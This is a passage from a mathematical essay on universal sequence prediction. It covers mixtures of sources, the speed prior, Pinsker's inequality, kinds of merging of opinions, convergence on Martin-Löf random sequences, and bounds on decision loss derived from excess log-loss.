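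One example is the class of all binary sequences in which the frequency of ones tends to 1/3, with each sequence treated as a deterministic source. A predictor that always gives a one the probability 1/3 loses 0.637 nats per symbol, and no predictor can guarantee less. The theorem implies that a mixture of deterministic sequences does equally well, even though each of them gives every symbol probability 0 or 1. There are about $e^{0.637n}$ strings of length $n$ in which about a third of the symbols are ones. For each string, the mixture includes one sequence from the class that begins with it, and all these sequences get equal weight. Whatever the true sequence is, one of them agrees with it for the first $n$ symbols, so the loss is about $0.637n$. Combining these mixtures for all $n$ adds only a logarithmic term to the loss.

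The earlier proof isn't precise enough for such classes, because it only guarantees a mixture with at most twice the best achievable average loss. The factor of two doesn't matter when the best average loss is zero. The 2016 proof removes it by grouping strings by how much more probability a source assigns them than $\rho$ does, and covering each group separately.

A more practical example is a coin that someone may secretly swap for another, on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the tosses. Ryabko gives the best achievable average as $\alpha(1-\tfrac12\log_2\alpha)$ bits, the loss from learning a new bias after each swap. With one swap per hundred tosses, that is 0.030 nats per toss. This figure omits the loss from discovering when the swaps happen. Suppose the coins alternate between two-headed and two-tailed ones. The times of the swaps then determine the whole sequence, and there are about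 $e^{0.056n}$ ways to choose them, so no predictor can guarantee an average below 0.056 nats. The best average is positive in both calculations, and a predictor that came close to it would be doing well despite its linear excess, so for classes like this one the slope of the excess is a better measure of a predictor than whether the excess is sublinear.

If the best achievable slope, or average excess loss, is positive, then no predictor is Pareto-optimal by this measure. Every predictor $\rho$ has a positive average excess on some source $\mu$. The predictor $\tfrac12(\rho+\mu)$ has an average excess of zero on $\mu$ and does no worse than $\rho$ on any other source, because mixing adds at most $\ln 2$ to the cumulative loss, which vanishes from the average.

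### A computable predictor: the speed prior

$M$ is incomputable, which raises the question of whether a computable predictor can succeed on a similarly broad class. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, answer it with a variant of $M$ that gives less weight to slow programs. They define

$$S(x) = \sum_p \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum runs over the same programs as for $M$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$. A program that needs a million steps counts for a millionth of what it would in $M$, as if it were 20 bits longer.

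Suppose a program of $\ell$ bits prints the first $n$ symbols of a sequence within $n^d$ steps. Keeping only that program's term gives $S(x_{1:n})\ge 2^{-\ell}/n^d$, so

$$D_n \le \ell\ln 2 + d\ln n.$$

This is dominance with coefficients that shrink like a power of $n$. For a 10-bit program that prints $n$ ones in about $n$ steps, the bound is 13.8 nats after 1,000 symbols, compared with 6.9 nats for $M$.

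Filan and colleagues extend the logarithmic bound to random sources that are estimable in polynomial time. A source with probabilities $\mu(x)$ is estimable in this sense if a program can calculate a function $\nu(x)$ that never falls below some fixed fraction of $\mu(x)$, in a number of steps that grows at most like a power of $n$. From this program, they build a machine that turns random bits into symbols by arithmetic decoding. The machine assigns each string $x$ an interval of width $\nu(x)$ between 0 and 1, and prints $x$ once the bits it has read locate a point inside that interval. It needs at most $-\log_2\nu(x)+2$ input bits to print $x$, and it runs in polynomial time. So $S(x)$ is at least $\mu(x)$ divided by a power of $n$, and the excess is $O(\log n)$, meaning at most a constant times $\log n$ for large $n$.

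Printing $n$ symbols takes at least $n$ steps, so, as Leike notes, $M(x)$ is at least $n$ times the speed prior's probability $S(x)$. The speed prior's next-symbol probabilities, like $M$'s, can sum to less than one. Unless we rescale them, its excess log-loss is at least $\ln n$ on every source. That bound grows with $n$, so the speed prior without rescaling would fail a bounded-excess criterion on every source.

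Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior in 2002. Up to a constant factor, it replaces $2^{-|p|}$ in the formula with $2^{-2|p|}$, so length counts twice. For deterministic sequences that a program can print in polynomial time, this change only doubles a constant, and Filan and colleagues prove that the excess is still logarithmic. For random sources, the input bits that encode the random symbols also count twice. The upper bound then includes the source's whole entropy, which can grow linearly, and is no better than the bound for a predictor that always predicts 1/2. Filan and colleagues suspect that Schmidhuber's version fails on some random sources but leave the question open.

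$S(x)$ is computable, but to approximate it to within a fixed percentage, the algorithm of Filan and colleagues needs a number of steps that is doubly exponential in the length $n$ of $x$. Programs longer than $k$ bits can together contribute as much as $1/(k+1)$ to $S(x)$, while $S(x)$ may be as small as $2^{-n}$. The algorithm therefore has to consider programs of up to roughly $2^n$ bits, and running them all takes about $2^{2^n}$ steps. For ten symbols, that is $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits. Exponential time is enough if a program can print the sequence in polynomial time.

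No algorithm can compute the speed prior in polynomial time, for much the same reason that no program can compute $M$. If one could, a program could print, in polynomial time, the sequence whose every symbol is the one the speed prior considers less likely. The speed prior would err at every step of this sequence, but its logarithmic bound on excess loss allows only logarithmically many errors on such a sequence. So the speed prior, like $M$, succeeds on a class that is too rich to include it.

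### No rate and no deadline

One objection is that the criterion concerns only the limit, so a predictor can fail for any finite number of tosses and still pass. For example, a predictor could assign probability 1/2 to heads for the first $10^{100}$ tosses and only then start using Laplace's rule. On a two-headed coin, its excess loss in the first phase is $10^{100}$ bits, but this is a constant, so its contribution to the average excess per toss goes to zero as $n$ grows. The predictor therefore succeeds on every coin, even though nobody will ever observe enough tosses to see it learn.

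Sublinear growth doesn't guarantee that the average excess loss per symbol falls quickly. A cumulative excess of $n/\ln\ln n$ nats is sublinear, but it averages 0.38 nats per symbol after a million symbols and still 0.18 after $10^{100}$.

The reply is to state the growth function as well as whether it is sublinear, as nearly all the results above do. With explicit constants, the growth function gives a time by which the average excess must fall below any chosen level. For Laplace's rule, the bound $\ln(n+1)$ guarantees an average excess below 0.01 nats from the 648th toss onwards. For a mixture that includes the source with weight $2^{-100}$, the same guarantee starts at about 6,930 symbols. The predictor that wastes its first $10^{100}$ tosses has a much worse growth function than Laplace's rule, even though both predictors meet the sublinear criterion.

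For each $n$, a class has a smallest worst-case excess, the lowest that a predictor designed for that $n$ can guarantee over the first $n$ symbols. Ryabko shows that mixing the best predictors for each length gives a single predictor that comes within about $2\ln n$ of this value for every $n$. That difference is about 28 nats after a million symbols. If the smallest worst-case excess is sublinear, the single predictor's excess is therefore sublinear too, at a rate that holds for the whole class.

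The theorem about mixtures also has a finite-time version. The 2016 paper left open whether a mixture could match the best predictor's speed as well as its limit. In the 2020 monograph, Ryabko states that for any class and any predictor, there is a mixture of sources from the class whose excess on each source is larger than the predictor's by at most $8\ln n$ plus a term of order $\ln\ln n$. After a million symbols, $8\ln n$ is 111 nats, which is small if the predictor's excess is in the thousands but large if the predictor is Laplace's rule, whose excess is at most 13.8 nats.

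For the broadest predictors, the reply is less satisfying. The bound for $M$ depends on the complexity of the source, which no program can compute in general, so we know that $M$ will eventually predict well but not how long that could take. Filan and colleagues point out that the constants in their $O(\log n)$ bounds also depend on the source.

For stationary sources, no growth function covers the class. Take a block of $n$ bits, repeat it for ever, and start reading at a random point in the block. The result is a stationary source, and its own expected loss is at most $\ln n$, because only the starting point is random. But if the block could be any of the $2^n$ possibilities, the first $n$ symbols look like fair coin tosses, and every predictor loses at least $n\ln 2$ on them, averaged over the blocks. So for any predictor and any $n$, there is a stationary source on which

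$$D_n \ge n\ln 2 - \ln n.$$

At 1,000 symbols, that is 686 nats, almost as much as a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 can lose. No predictor could meet a criterion that required one sublinear rate for all stationary sources. Boris Ryabko's mixture would fail it too, because the mixture succeeds on each of these sources at a rate that depends on the source.

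## From small excess loss to converging predictions

Excess log-loss is a sum over many steps, so a small total doesn't directly show how close any one forecast is to the true probabilities. We therefore use an inequality that bounds each forecast's error by its relative entropy. Summing this inequality over the sequence shows that the errors converge to zero if the excess is bounded, and that their average converges to zero if the excess is only sublinear.

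### Pinsker's inequality

Given the symbols before step $t$, let $d_t$ be the relative entropy between the true and predicted distributions of the next symbol, and let

$$a_t = \sum_a \bigl|\mu(a \mid x_{<t})-\rho(a \mid x_{<t})\bigr|$$

be the absolute distance between them. Pinsker's inequality states that

$$a_t^2 \le 2d_t.$$

We already have this for two symbols. If the true probability of a 1 is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the relative entropy is at least $2(p-q)^2$, and $a_t = 2|p-q|$. With a larger alphabet, we can group the symbols whose probability the predictor underestimates into one symbol and the rest into another. Grouping can't raise the relative entropy, and it doesn't change the absolute distance because the errors within each group have the same sign. So the bound for two symbols also holds for larger alphabets.

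We can also separate one symbol from the rest, which shows that a forecast off by more than 0.1 on any one symbol has a relative entropy above 0.02 nats. As the comparison with squared loss showed, no such inequality holds in the other direction unless the forecasts stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1.

### Bounded excess

Summing Pinsker's inequality over the steps and taking expectations gives

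$$\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t^2\right] \le 2D_n.$$

If $D_n$ never exceeds a bound $B$, the expected sum of the squared errors over the infinite sequence is at most $2B$. A non-negative sum with a finite expectation is almost surely finite, and the terms of a finite sum go to zero. So $a_t \to 0$ almost surely, not just on average. Solomonoff proved this in 1978 for the universal mixture on binary sequences, and Hutter gives the version for any finite alphabet. For a mixture that includes the source with weight $w$, $B$ is $\ln(1/w)$.

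The same sum limits the number of bad forecasts. For a source with a 100-bit description, $B$ is about 69 nats. Hutter's general bound on the expected number of steps with an error above $\varepsilon$ is $B/\varepsilon^2$, or about 6,900 steps for errors above 0.1. Each such error adds at least 0.02 nats to the sum, so the expected number is at most half that, about 3,450. Solomonoff's binary bound already includes this factor of two in the form given by Hutter and Muchnik (2007) in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*.

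An expected number of 3,450 could still conceal a few sequences with vastly more errors. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds $k$ times its expectation with probability at most $1/k$, which tells us only that 13,900 or more errors have a probability of at most about 1/4. Hutter and Muchnik prove a much stronger result with another measure of error, the Hellinger distance

$$h_t = \sum_a \Bigl(\sqrt{\rho(a \mid x_{<t})}-\sqrt{\mu(a \mid x_{<t})}\Bigr)^2.$$

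It is never more than $d_t$ and never less than $a_t^2/4$.

Their proof constructs a third distribution $R$, whose probabilities for the next symbol are proportional to $\sqrt{\mu\rho}$. Before rescaling, these numbers add up to at most $1-h_t/2$, which is at most $e^{-h_t/2}$. Rescaling therefore multiplies them by at least $e^{h_t/2}$ at each step, and over $n$ steps we get

$$\frac{R(x_{1:n})}{\mu(x_{1:n})} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{\rho(x_{1:n})}{\mu(x_{1:n})}}\;\exp\Bigl(\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{n}h_t\Bigr).$$

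By dominance, the square root is at least $\sqrt w$. The expectation of the left side under the source is at most 1, because $R$'s probabilities add up to 1. So the expectation of $\exp(\frac12\sum h_t)$ is at most $1/\sqrt w$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that $\sum h_t$ reaches $\ln(1/w)+c$ is then at most $e^{-c/2}$.

For a Bayesian mixture with $w = 2^{-100}$, an error above 0.1 on any symbol makes $h_t$ larger than 0.01. The probability of 13,900 or more such errors is therefore at most $2^{-50}$ (less than one in $10^{15}$), instead of at most 1/4.

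### Sublinear excess

The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the bound on squared errors also gives

$$\mathbf{E}\left[\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t\right] \le \sqrt{\frac{2D_n}{n}}.$$

If $D_n$ is sublinear, the right side goes to zero, and so does the expected average error. For example, if the average excess is 0.001 nats per symbol, the expected share of forecasts that are off by more than 0.1 is at most 5%.

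The criterion applies only to forecasts of the next symbol, but the conclusion extends to forecasts any fixed number of symbols ahead. By the chain rule, the expected relative entropy for the next seven symbols is the sum of seven one-step terms. When we add this up over all starting points, each one-step term appears at most seven times, so the average for seven-symbol forecasts is at most about seven times the single-symbol average and also goes to zero.

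Sublinear excess doesn't guarantee that the predictions converge. Suppose the source produces only ones, and the predictor assigns them probability 1 except at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it assigns probability 1/2. Each exception adds one bit to the excess. After $2^{20}$ steps the excess is 20 bits, or about 0.00002 bits per symbol, but the forecast is still wrong by 1/2 infinitely often.

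Ryabko and Hutter use the same construction with exceptions at steps that are further apart. By spacing them widely enough, we can make the excess grow as slowly as we like, as long as it still goes to infinity. So only a bounded excess can guarantee convergence at every step. Forecasts can still converge when the excess is unbounded. For example, Laplace's rule has unbounded excess on every coin, but its forecasts converge to the true bias by the law of large numbers.

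### Expected and almost-sure convergence

$D_n$ is an average over all the sequences a source could produce, but a forecaster sees only one of them. The average can make a predictor look much worse than it is on almost every sequence, and it can also hide failures that occur on almost every sequence.

To see how it can look worse, suppose the source is a fair coin producing ones and zeros. As long as only ones have appeared, the predictor gives a zero at step $k$ the probability $\exp(-4^k)$. After the first zero, it always assigns probability 1/2 to each outcome. A zero almost surely appears eventually, and every forecast after that is exactly right. But $D_n$ grows exponentially. The tosses before step $k$ are all ones with probability $2^{-(k-1)}$, and the relative entropy at step $k$ is then about $4^k/2$, so step $k$ adds about $2^k$ nats to $D_n$. The total is about 2,045 nats after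 ten tosses and 2.1 million after twenty. Nearly all of it comes from very unlikely runs with enormous losses. Half of all sequences begin with a zero, and on those the predictor's total log-loss is only 3.3 nats more than the source's.

An example of hidden failures also uses a fair coin. Let block $k$ consist of tosses $2^k$ to $2^{k+1}-1$. The predictor gives heads a probability of 1/2 throughout block $k$ unless the previous block began with at least $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ heads in a row, which happens with probability between $1/(2k)$ and $1/k$. In that case, it gives heads a probability of 0.9 throughout the block.

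A bad block adds 0.51 nats per toss, but bad blocks become less and less likely, so $D_n/n$ goes to zero. After a million tosses, $D_n/n$ is about 0.018. However, the runs are independent because they use different tosses, and their probabilities sum to infinity. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, infinitely many blocks are almost surely bad. At the end of each bad block, more than half of the forecasts so far have been off by 0.4, so the average error is back above 0.2. The average error on a single sequence therefore almost surely fails to converge, even though its expectation goes to zero.

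These relapses are very rare, with one bad block expected between toss $2^{17}$ and toss $2^{65}$. By Markov's inequality, sublinear excess guarantees that the average error is probably small at any given late step, but it doesn't guarantee that this error will stay small from some step onwards.

The literature sometimes treats the two versions as the same. Leike states that forecasts converge on average if the sum of the relative entropies along the sequence is almost surely sublinear, and then restates that condition as sublinear $D_n$. The argument applies Pinsker's inequality to one sequence at a time, so it proves only the almost-sure version. Leike also states in the summary that relative entropy is sublinear whenever $\frac1n\ln(\rho/\mu)$ almost surely goes to zero, but the predictor with $\exp(-4^k)$ is a counterexample. Ryabko's 2020 monograph distinguishes the two versions, and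 its diagram of implications has no arrow between them.

### Three kinds of merging

Research on the almost-sure version began with a question about belief. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* puts it as whether two people with different prior beliefs will eventually agree if they keep observing the same data. Here, one of the two sets of beliefs is the source itself. There are three kinds of agreement, and each has to hold almost surely under the source:

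- Strong merging means that the largest difference between the predictor's and the source's probabilities, over all future events, goes to zero. The events can concern the infinite future, such as whether the share of heads tends to 2/3.
- Weak merging requires this only for events that concern the next $d$ symbols, for each fixed $d$.
- Almost weak merging requires it only on average over time, so the predictor can go wrong on a vanishing fraction of steps.

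Strong merging implies weak merging, which implies almost weak merging. All three depend on how the likelihood ratio

$$Y_n = \frac{\rho(x_{1:n})}{\mu(x_{1:n})}$$

behaves as symbols arrive. Its logarithm is the predictor's lead over the source in total log-loss, which is usually negative. If every next symbol is possible under the source, the expected value of $Y_{n+1}$, given the past, is $Y_n$ multiplied by the sum of the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol, so it equals $Y_n$. A process with this property is a martingale. (If the source rules out some symbols, the expected next value can be lower, which makes $Y_n$ a supermartingale.) Joseph Doob proved that a non-negative process of this kind almost surely converges to a finite limit. $Y_n$ therefore can't grow without limit, and the probability that the predictor is ever 5 nats ahead of the source is at most $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%.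 But $Y_n$ can go to zero, and the kind of merging depends on whether it does and how quickly.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the predictor merges strongly if the source is absolutely continuous with respect to it, meaning that every event with probability zero under the predictor also has probability zero under the source. This condition holds exactly when $Y_n$ almost surely converges to a positive number. For any continuation of the sequence from step $m$ to step $n$, the predictor's probability divided by the source's is $Y_n/Y_m$. Once $Y_n$ has settled near a positive limit, this ratio is close to 1 for nearly all continuations, so the two distributions over the future nearly coincide.

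*Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1992; journal version 1994) studies several kinds of merging. It proves the converse of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem for predictors that give positive probability to every string the source can produce. Ryabko uses the theorem and its converse to prove that if some predictor merges strongly with every source in a class, then so does a mixture of countably many sources from the class. Any positive weights work, because changing them doesn't change which events have probability zero. But the wrong weights can prevent a mixture from achieving sublinear excess loss.

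Absolute continuity is weaker than dominance. The predictor with $\exp(-4^k)$ merges strongly with the fair coin, since $Y_n$ stops changing after the first zero. So strong merging doesn't imply sublinear excess.

Strong merging concerns the infinite future, but one-step forecasts are enough to test it. If the predictor gives positive probability to every string the source can produce, strong merging holds exactly when the sum of the $h_t$ is almost surely finite. In *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, Vovk (2007) traces results of this kind to Kabanov and colleagues (1977) and Kakutani (1948), and proves a version that doesn't need a source.

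In Vovk's version, two forecasters predict the same sequence, and a gambler bets against each of them at the odds that forecaster offers. If both gamblers start with £1 and choose their bets in proportion to the square roots of ratios between the forecasts, the product of their capitals grows by a factor of

$$\Bigl(\sum_a\sqrt{P(a)\,Q(a)}\Bigr)^{-2}$$

at each step, where $P$ and $Q$ are the two forecasts. The factor is the same whichever symbol occurs. If one forecaster always gives heads 1/2 and the other always gives it 0.6, the product is about 25,700 after 1,000 tosses, so at least one gambler has £160 or more. *Logic of subjective probability* (2023) uses this result, a version of Jeffreys's law, to show that two forecasters can't both perform well while giving very different predictions.

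A finite sum also constrains how fast errors shrink. *The speed of rational learning* (1999) shows that under absolute continuity, one-step errors shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt t$, except on a vanishing fraction of steps. It also shows that merging at a rate of about $1/t$ is fast enough to imply absolute continuity. Errors of exactly $1/t$ are slightly too large. On the always-heads coin, Laplace's rule has an error of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, but the probability it gives to $n$ heads is $1/(n+1)$, which goes to zero, so absolute continuity fails.

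Laplace's rule is an example of weak merging, a concept Miller and Sanchirico credit to Kalai and Lehrer. For a coin of any bias, the rule's forecasts for the next few tosses converge to the true probabilities, but the rule assigns probability zero to the event that the share of heads tends to exactly 2/3. For many purposes this doesn't matter. Noguchi (2015) points out that weak merging is enough for players in a repeated game to learn to play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

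Weak merging occurs if $Y_{n+1}/Y_n$ almost surely tends to 1. This quotient is the ratio between the probabilities that the predictor and the source gave to the symbol that occurred. If the forecasts kept differing by some fixed amount, symbols on which they disagree would keep occurring, so the quotient couldn't tend to 1.

The converse holds only in probability, meaning that at any given late step the quotient is probably close to 1. Suppose zeros occur independently with probability $1/(t+2)$ at step $t$, and the predictor assigns them probability $2/(t+2)$. The difference between these probabilities goes to 0, so the predictor merges weakly. But the source's probabilities for zeros add up to infinity, so zeros almost surely keep occurring, and each one doubles $Y_n$.

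The third kind of merging is the closest to the sublinear criterion. Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, introduced it in 1996 and proved that it follows if

$$\frac1n\ln Y_n \to 0 \quad\text{almost surely.}$$

We can derive this from the distribution $R$ in Hutter and Muchnik's proof. The ratio $R/\mu$ is also a non-negative martingale or supermartingale under the source, so it almost surely stays below some finite number, which may depend on the sequence. Taking logarithms in the inequality for $R/\mu$ gives

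$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}h_t \;\le\; \ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\rho(x_{1:n})} + C,$$

where $C$ is finite and depends on the sequence but not on $n$. If the logarithm is sublinear, the average of the $h_t$ goes to zero, and so does the average of the $a_t$. This is a counterpart, for a single sequence, of the bound on expected squared errors.

Lehrer and Smorodinsky also show that almost weak merging holds if the predictor is "diffused around" the source, which roughly means that it gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the source. A mixture of coins with rational biases is diffused around every coin. As Leike explains, this is why $M$ merges almost weakly even with a coin whose bias no program can compute.

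Almost weak merging doesn't require $\frac1n\ln Y_n$ to go to zero. The predictor from the comparison with squared loss, which gave probability $e^{-t}$ to a one at steps $t = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on, merges almost weakly even though its loss grows linearly. Leike states a partial converse that excludes such cases by requiring $Y_{n+1}/Y_n$ to stay above some positive number in the long run.

Sublinear excess is Lehrer and Smorodinsky's condition stated in expectation, since $D_n/n$ is the expectation of $-\frac1n\ln Y_n$. The table lists the conditions from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

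| Condition on $Y_n=\rho/\mu$ | What follows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never below $w$ (dominance) | Strong merging, and an expected total squared error of at most $2\ln(1/w)$ | A mixture that includes the source |
| Almost surely has a positive limit (absolute continuity) | Strong merging | Fair coin, with $\exp(-4^k)$ for a first zero at step $k$ |
| $Y_{n+1}/Y_n\to1$ almost surely | Weak merging | Laplace's rule on any coin |
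| $\frac1n\ln Y_n\to0$ almost surely | Almost weak merging | Source of ones, with forecasts of 1/2 at steps 2, 4, 8, … |
| $\frac1n\mathbf{E}[\ln Y_n]\to0$ (sublinear excess) | Average error goes to zero in expectation | Fair coin, with forecasts of 0.9 in rare blocks |

### A question from 2006

Dominance with coefficients $c_n$ guarantees sublinear excess if $\frac1n\ln(1/c_n)$ goes to zero. Ryabko and Hutter asked in 2006 whether the same condition also gives almost-sure convergence on average, either for relative entropy or at least for absolute distance. They proved both under the stronger condition

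$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(\ln(1/c_n))^2}{n^2}<\infty.$$

Their proof compares the realised log-ratio at each step with its expectation, the relative entropy $d_t$. The differences average out by a law of large numbers for martingales, and this step introduces the square. A summary table in the paper omits the square and so gives a stronger result than they prove. The condition covers coefficients that shrink like a power of $n$, as those of Laplace's rule do, and even $\exp(-\sqrt n/\ln n)$, but not $\exp(-n^{0.9})$. Ryabko's monograph still listed both parts of the question as open in 2020.

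For absolute distance, Lehrer and Smorodinsky's theorem had already shown that the answer is yes. Dominance with coefficients gives $\ln Y_n \ge -\ln(1/c_n)$ on every sequence, and Doob's theorem implies that $\ln Y_n$ does not grow without limit. So if $\frac1n\ln(1/c_n)$ goes to zero, $\frac1n\ln Y_n$ almost surely does too, and almost weak merging follows. Leike's thesis states these two steps as separate results but doesn't connect them to the open question.

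For relative entropy, the answer is no. The counterexample uses the same blocks as before, from step $2^k$ to step $2^{k+1}-1$, starting with $k=2$. At each step of block $k$, the source independently produces a 1 with probability $(\ln k)/2^k$. Until a 1 appears in the block, the predictor gives a 1 the much smaller probability $\exp(-2^k/\ln k)$. For the rest of the block, it uses the true probabilities.

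In block $k$, the predictor can lose at most $2^k/\ln k$ nats more than the source. That is a vanishing fraction of the block's length, so the coefficients satisfy the condition in the question. But the block contains no 1 at all with probability about $1/k$. When that happens, the relative entropy is close to

$$\frac{\ln k}{2^k}\cdot\frac{2^k}{\ln k} = 1 \text{ nat}$$

at every step of the block, and the average over all steps so far is about 1/2 or more by the end of it. Since the blocks are independent and $1/k$ adds up to infinity, this almost surely happens infinitely often.

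In these blocks, the predictor's probabilities are never off by more than $(\ln k)/2^k$, and its actual loss is slightly lower than the source's. The relative entropy is still high because it includes the huge loss that a 1 would have caused, although no 1 appeared. Almost-sure convergence of the average relative entropy is therefore a stricter requirement than accurate forecasts and a small actual loss.

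### Individual random sequences

$M$ has bounded excess loss on every computable source, so its forecasts almost surely converge to the true probabilities. Convergence can still fail on a set of sequences with probability zero. Some of these exceptions are unsurprising. For example, a fair coin could land heads forever, and $M$'s probability for heads would then tend to 1 instead of 1/2. Almost-sure convergence does not settle whether $M$'s forecasts converge on every sequence that looks random.

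The standard way to make "looks random" precise is due to Per Martin-Löf. In a form that Leonid Levin gave in 1973, a sequence is random for a computable source $\mu$ if there is a constant $c$ such that

$$M(x_{1:n}) \le c\,\mu(x_{1:n}) \quad\text{for every } n.$$

In other words, $M$'s total log-loss never falls more than a constant below the source's. The all-heads sequence fails this test for a fair coin, because the probability $M$ gives to $n$ heads stays at or above a fixed positive constant as $n$ grows, while the coin gives them probability $2^{-n}$. The random sequences together have probability one, and each obeys the law of large numbers and passes every other effective statistical test.

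On a random sequence, this definition bounds $M/\mu$ above and dominance bounds it below. These bounds alone don't guarantee that the predictions converge, because a bounded ratio can still oscillate. Suppose $M/\mu$ alternated forever between 1 and 1.2 on some sequence of fair coin tosses. $M$'s forecasts for the symbols that occur would then alternate between 0.6 and 0.42 instead of converging to 1/2, although the total losses of $M$ and $\mu$ would never differ by more than about 0.18 nats. Hutter and Muchnik report that two earlier publications contain an erroneous proof of convergence on random sequences.

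Hutter and Muchnik prove that at least one version of $M$ fails to converge to the correct forecast of 1/2 on a sequence $\alpha$ that is random for the fair coin. They construct $\alpha$ to be roughly the first such sequence in alphabetical order. They then average any version of $M$ with a second, specially built function, which gives another version of $M$. On $\alpha$, at least one of these two versions gives forecasts that differ from 1/2 by more than a fixed amount on a non-vanishing fraction of steps, so even its average error over the steps does not converge to zero.

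This is consistent with the definition of randomness, even though a gambler who knows $M$'s forecasts exactly can exploit them to get infinitely rich on $\alpha$. The gambler bets against the fair coin according to the distribution $R$, so their capital is $R/\mu$. If $M$'s forecasts on $\alpha$ don't converge to 1/2, the sum of the $h_t$ is infinite. Because $M/\mu$ never falls below a positive number, $R/\mu$ then grows without limit. Martin-Löf's definition rules out only winning strategies whose capital a program can approximate from below, and this gambler's capital can't be approximated that way.

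Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some other version of $M$ converges on every random sequence. Leike reports that Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2013 and 2015 that $M$ doesn't in general converge on every random sequence.

A predictor that isn't universal can converge on every random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik construct one, $W$, by mixing a narrower class of semimeasures than $M$ does. A program can approximate $W$ from below, as it can $M$, but $W$ doesn't dominate everything that $M$ dominates. The proof uses a mixture of all computable distributions, which is harder to compute than $M$. It shows that the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities on every random sequence, and that $W$'s forecasts converge to the mixture's. On a given sequence, the bound on the mixture's total Hellinger distance from the source is exponential in how far $M$ ever gets ahead of the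 source, and doubly exponential in the complexity of the source. For $M$, the bound on the expected total is only linear in that complexity.

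## What small excess loss guarantees for decisions

A predictor with small excess log-loss assigns probabilities close to the true ones on average, so anyone who acts on them does nearly as well, on average, as someone who knows the source.

### From forecasts to actions

Suppose that at each step a decision maker chooses an action, then sees the next symbol and suffers a loss that depends on both. The natural rule is to take the action with the smallest expected loss under the predictor's probabilities. Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, gives the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses:

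| Loss | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sunglasses | 0 | 1 |

If rain has probability $r$, the expected loss is $0.3-0.2r$ with the umbrella and $r$ with the sunglasses, so the umbrella is better when $r$ exceeds 1/4. Any choice between two actions on a binary sequence has a threshold like this, unless one action is at least as good as the other whatever happens.

An inaccurate forecast increases expected loss only if it falls on the wrong side of the decision threshold. If the true probability of rain is 0.3 and the forecast is 0.2, someone who acts on it wears sunglasses and has an expected loss of 0.3 instead of 0.24. A forecast of 0.9 would have been much less accurate but would have led to the right choice.

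To limit the harm in general, let $s$ be the action that looks best under the predictor's probabilities and $m$ the one that is best under the true ones. Write $\ell(a,y)$ for the loss from action $y$ when symbol $a$ occurs, and leave out the past symbols to keep the formula short. Under the predictor's probabilities, $s$ has no higher expected loss than $m$, so

$$\sum_a \mu(a)\bigl[\ell(a,s)-\ell(a,m)\bigr] \le \sum_a \bigl[\mu(a)-\rho(a)\bigr]\bigl[\ell(a,s)-\ell(a,m)\bigr] \le \sum_a|\mu(a)-\rho(a)| \le \sqrt{2d_t}.$$

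The second inequality holds because losses between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, and the third is Pinsker's inequality. Let $L_n^\rho$ be the total expected loss over $n$ steps of someone who acts on the predictor's probabilities, and $L_n^\mu$ that of someone who acts on the true ones. Averaging over the steps gives

$$\frac{L_n^\rho-L_n^\mu}{n} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D_n}{n}}.$$

In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter credits this result to Merhav and Feder and describes it as the first general bound whose only assumption about the loss is that it is bounded.

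If $D_n$ is sublinear, the extra loss per step goes to zero. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the loss, so this holds for all losses between 0 and 1 at once. This is one of the main reasons for using sublinear excess log-loss as a common measure. For example, a farmer, an airline and a pedestrian can use the same rain forecasts with different thresholds. If the average excess log-loss is 0.001 nats, none of them loses more than 0.045 extra per day on average. Hutter points out that the loss may also change from step to step and depend on the past. If losses span an interval of width $R$ instead of 1, we multiply the bound by $R$. Sancetta also derives bounds for Bayesian predictions under "almost arbitrary loss functions" from bounds on relative entropy.

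### Hutter's bound

The bound above allows a total extra loss of $\sqrt{2nD_n}$, which grows with $n$ even if the informed decision maker hardly ever loses anything. Hutter proves a bound that depends on the informed loss instead:

$$0 \le L_n^\rho - L_n^\mu \le 2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_n^\mu D_n}.$$

For example, suppose a source has a 100-bit description, so that $D_n$ is at most about 69 nats. Suppose also that each wrong guess has loss 1 and the informed guesser makes 10,000 errors in a million symbols. The learner then makes at most 138 + 1,661, or about 1,800, extra errors, compared with about 11,700 under the earlier bound. If the informed guesser never errs, the learner makes at most 138 errors on the whole infinite sequence, although the halving argument for deterministic sources lowers this bound to 100.

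The bound requires only a value for $D_n$, so the predictor need not be a mixture. The speed prior's excess log-loss grows logarithmically on sources estimable in polynomial time, so Filan and colleagues bound its extra loss by $O(\sqrt{n\log n})$.

The square root appears because slightly wrong probabilities add very little relative entropy. Suppose the learner and the informed guesser guess different symbols at some step, and the learner's guess is more likely to be wrong by $x$. The predictor must have ranked the two symbols in the wrong order, so the relative entropy at that step is at least $x^2/2$. If $x$ is 0.01, that is 0.00005 nats. A fixed amount of relative entropy therefore allows the most extra errors when it is spread in small amounts over many steps. If the guesses differ at $Q$ steps, the expected number of extra errors is at most $\sqrt{2QD_n}$.

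Whenever two guesses differ, at least one of them is wrong, so $Q$ is at most the sum of the two error counts. Writing $E^\rho$ and $E^\mu$ for the expected errors of the learner and the informed guesser, we get

$$(E^\rho-E^\mu)^2 \le 2(E^\rho+E^\mu)D_n,$$

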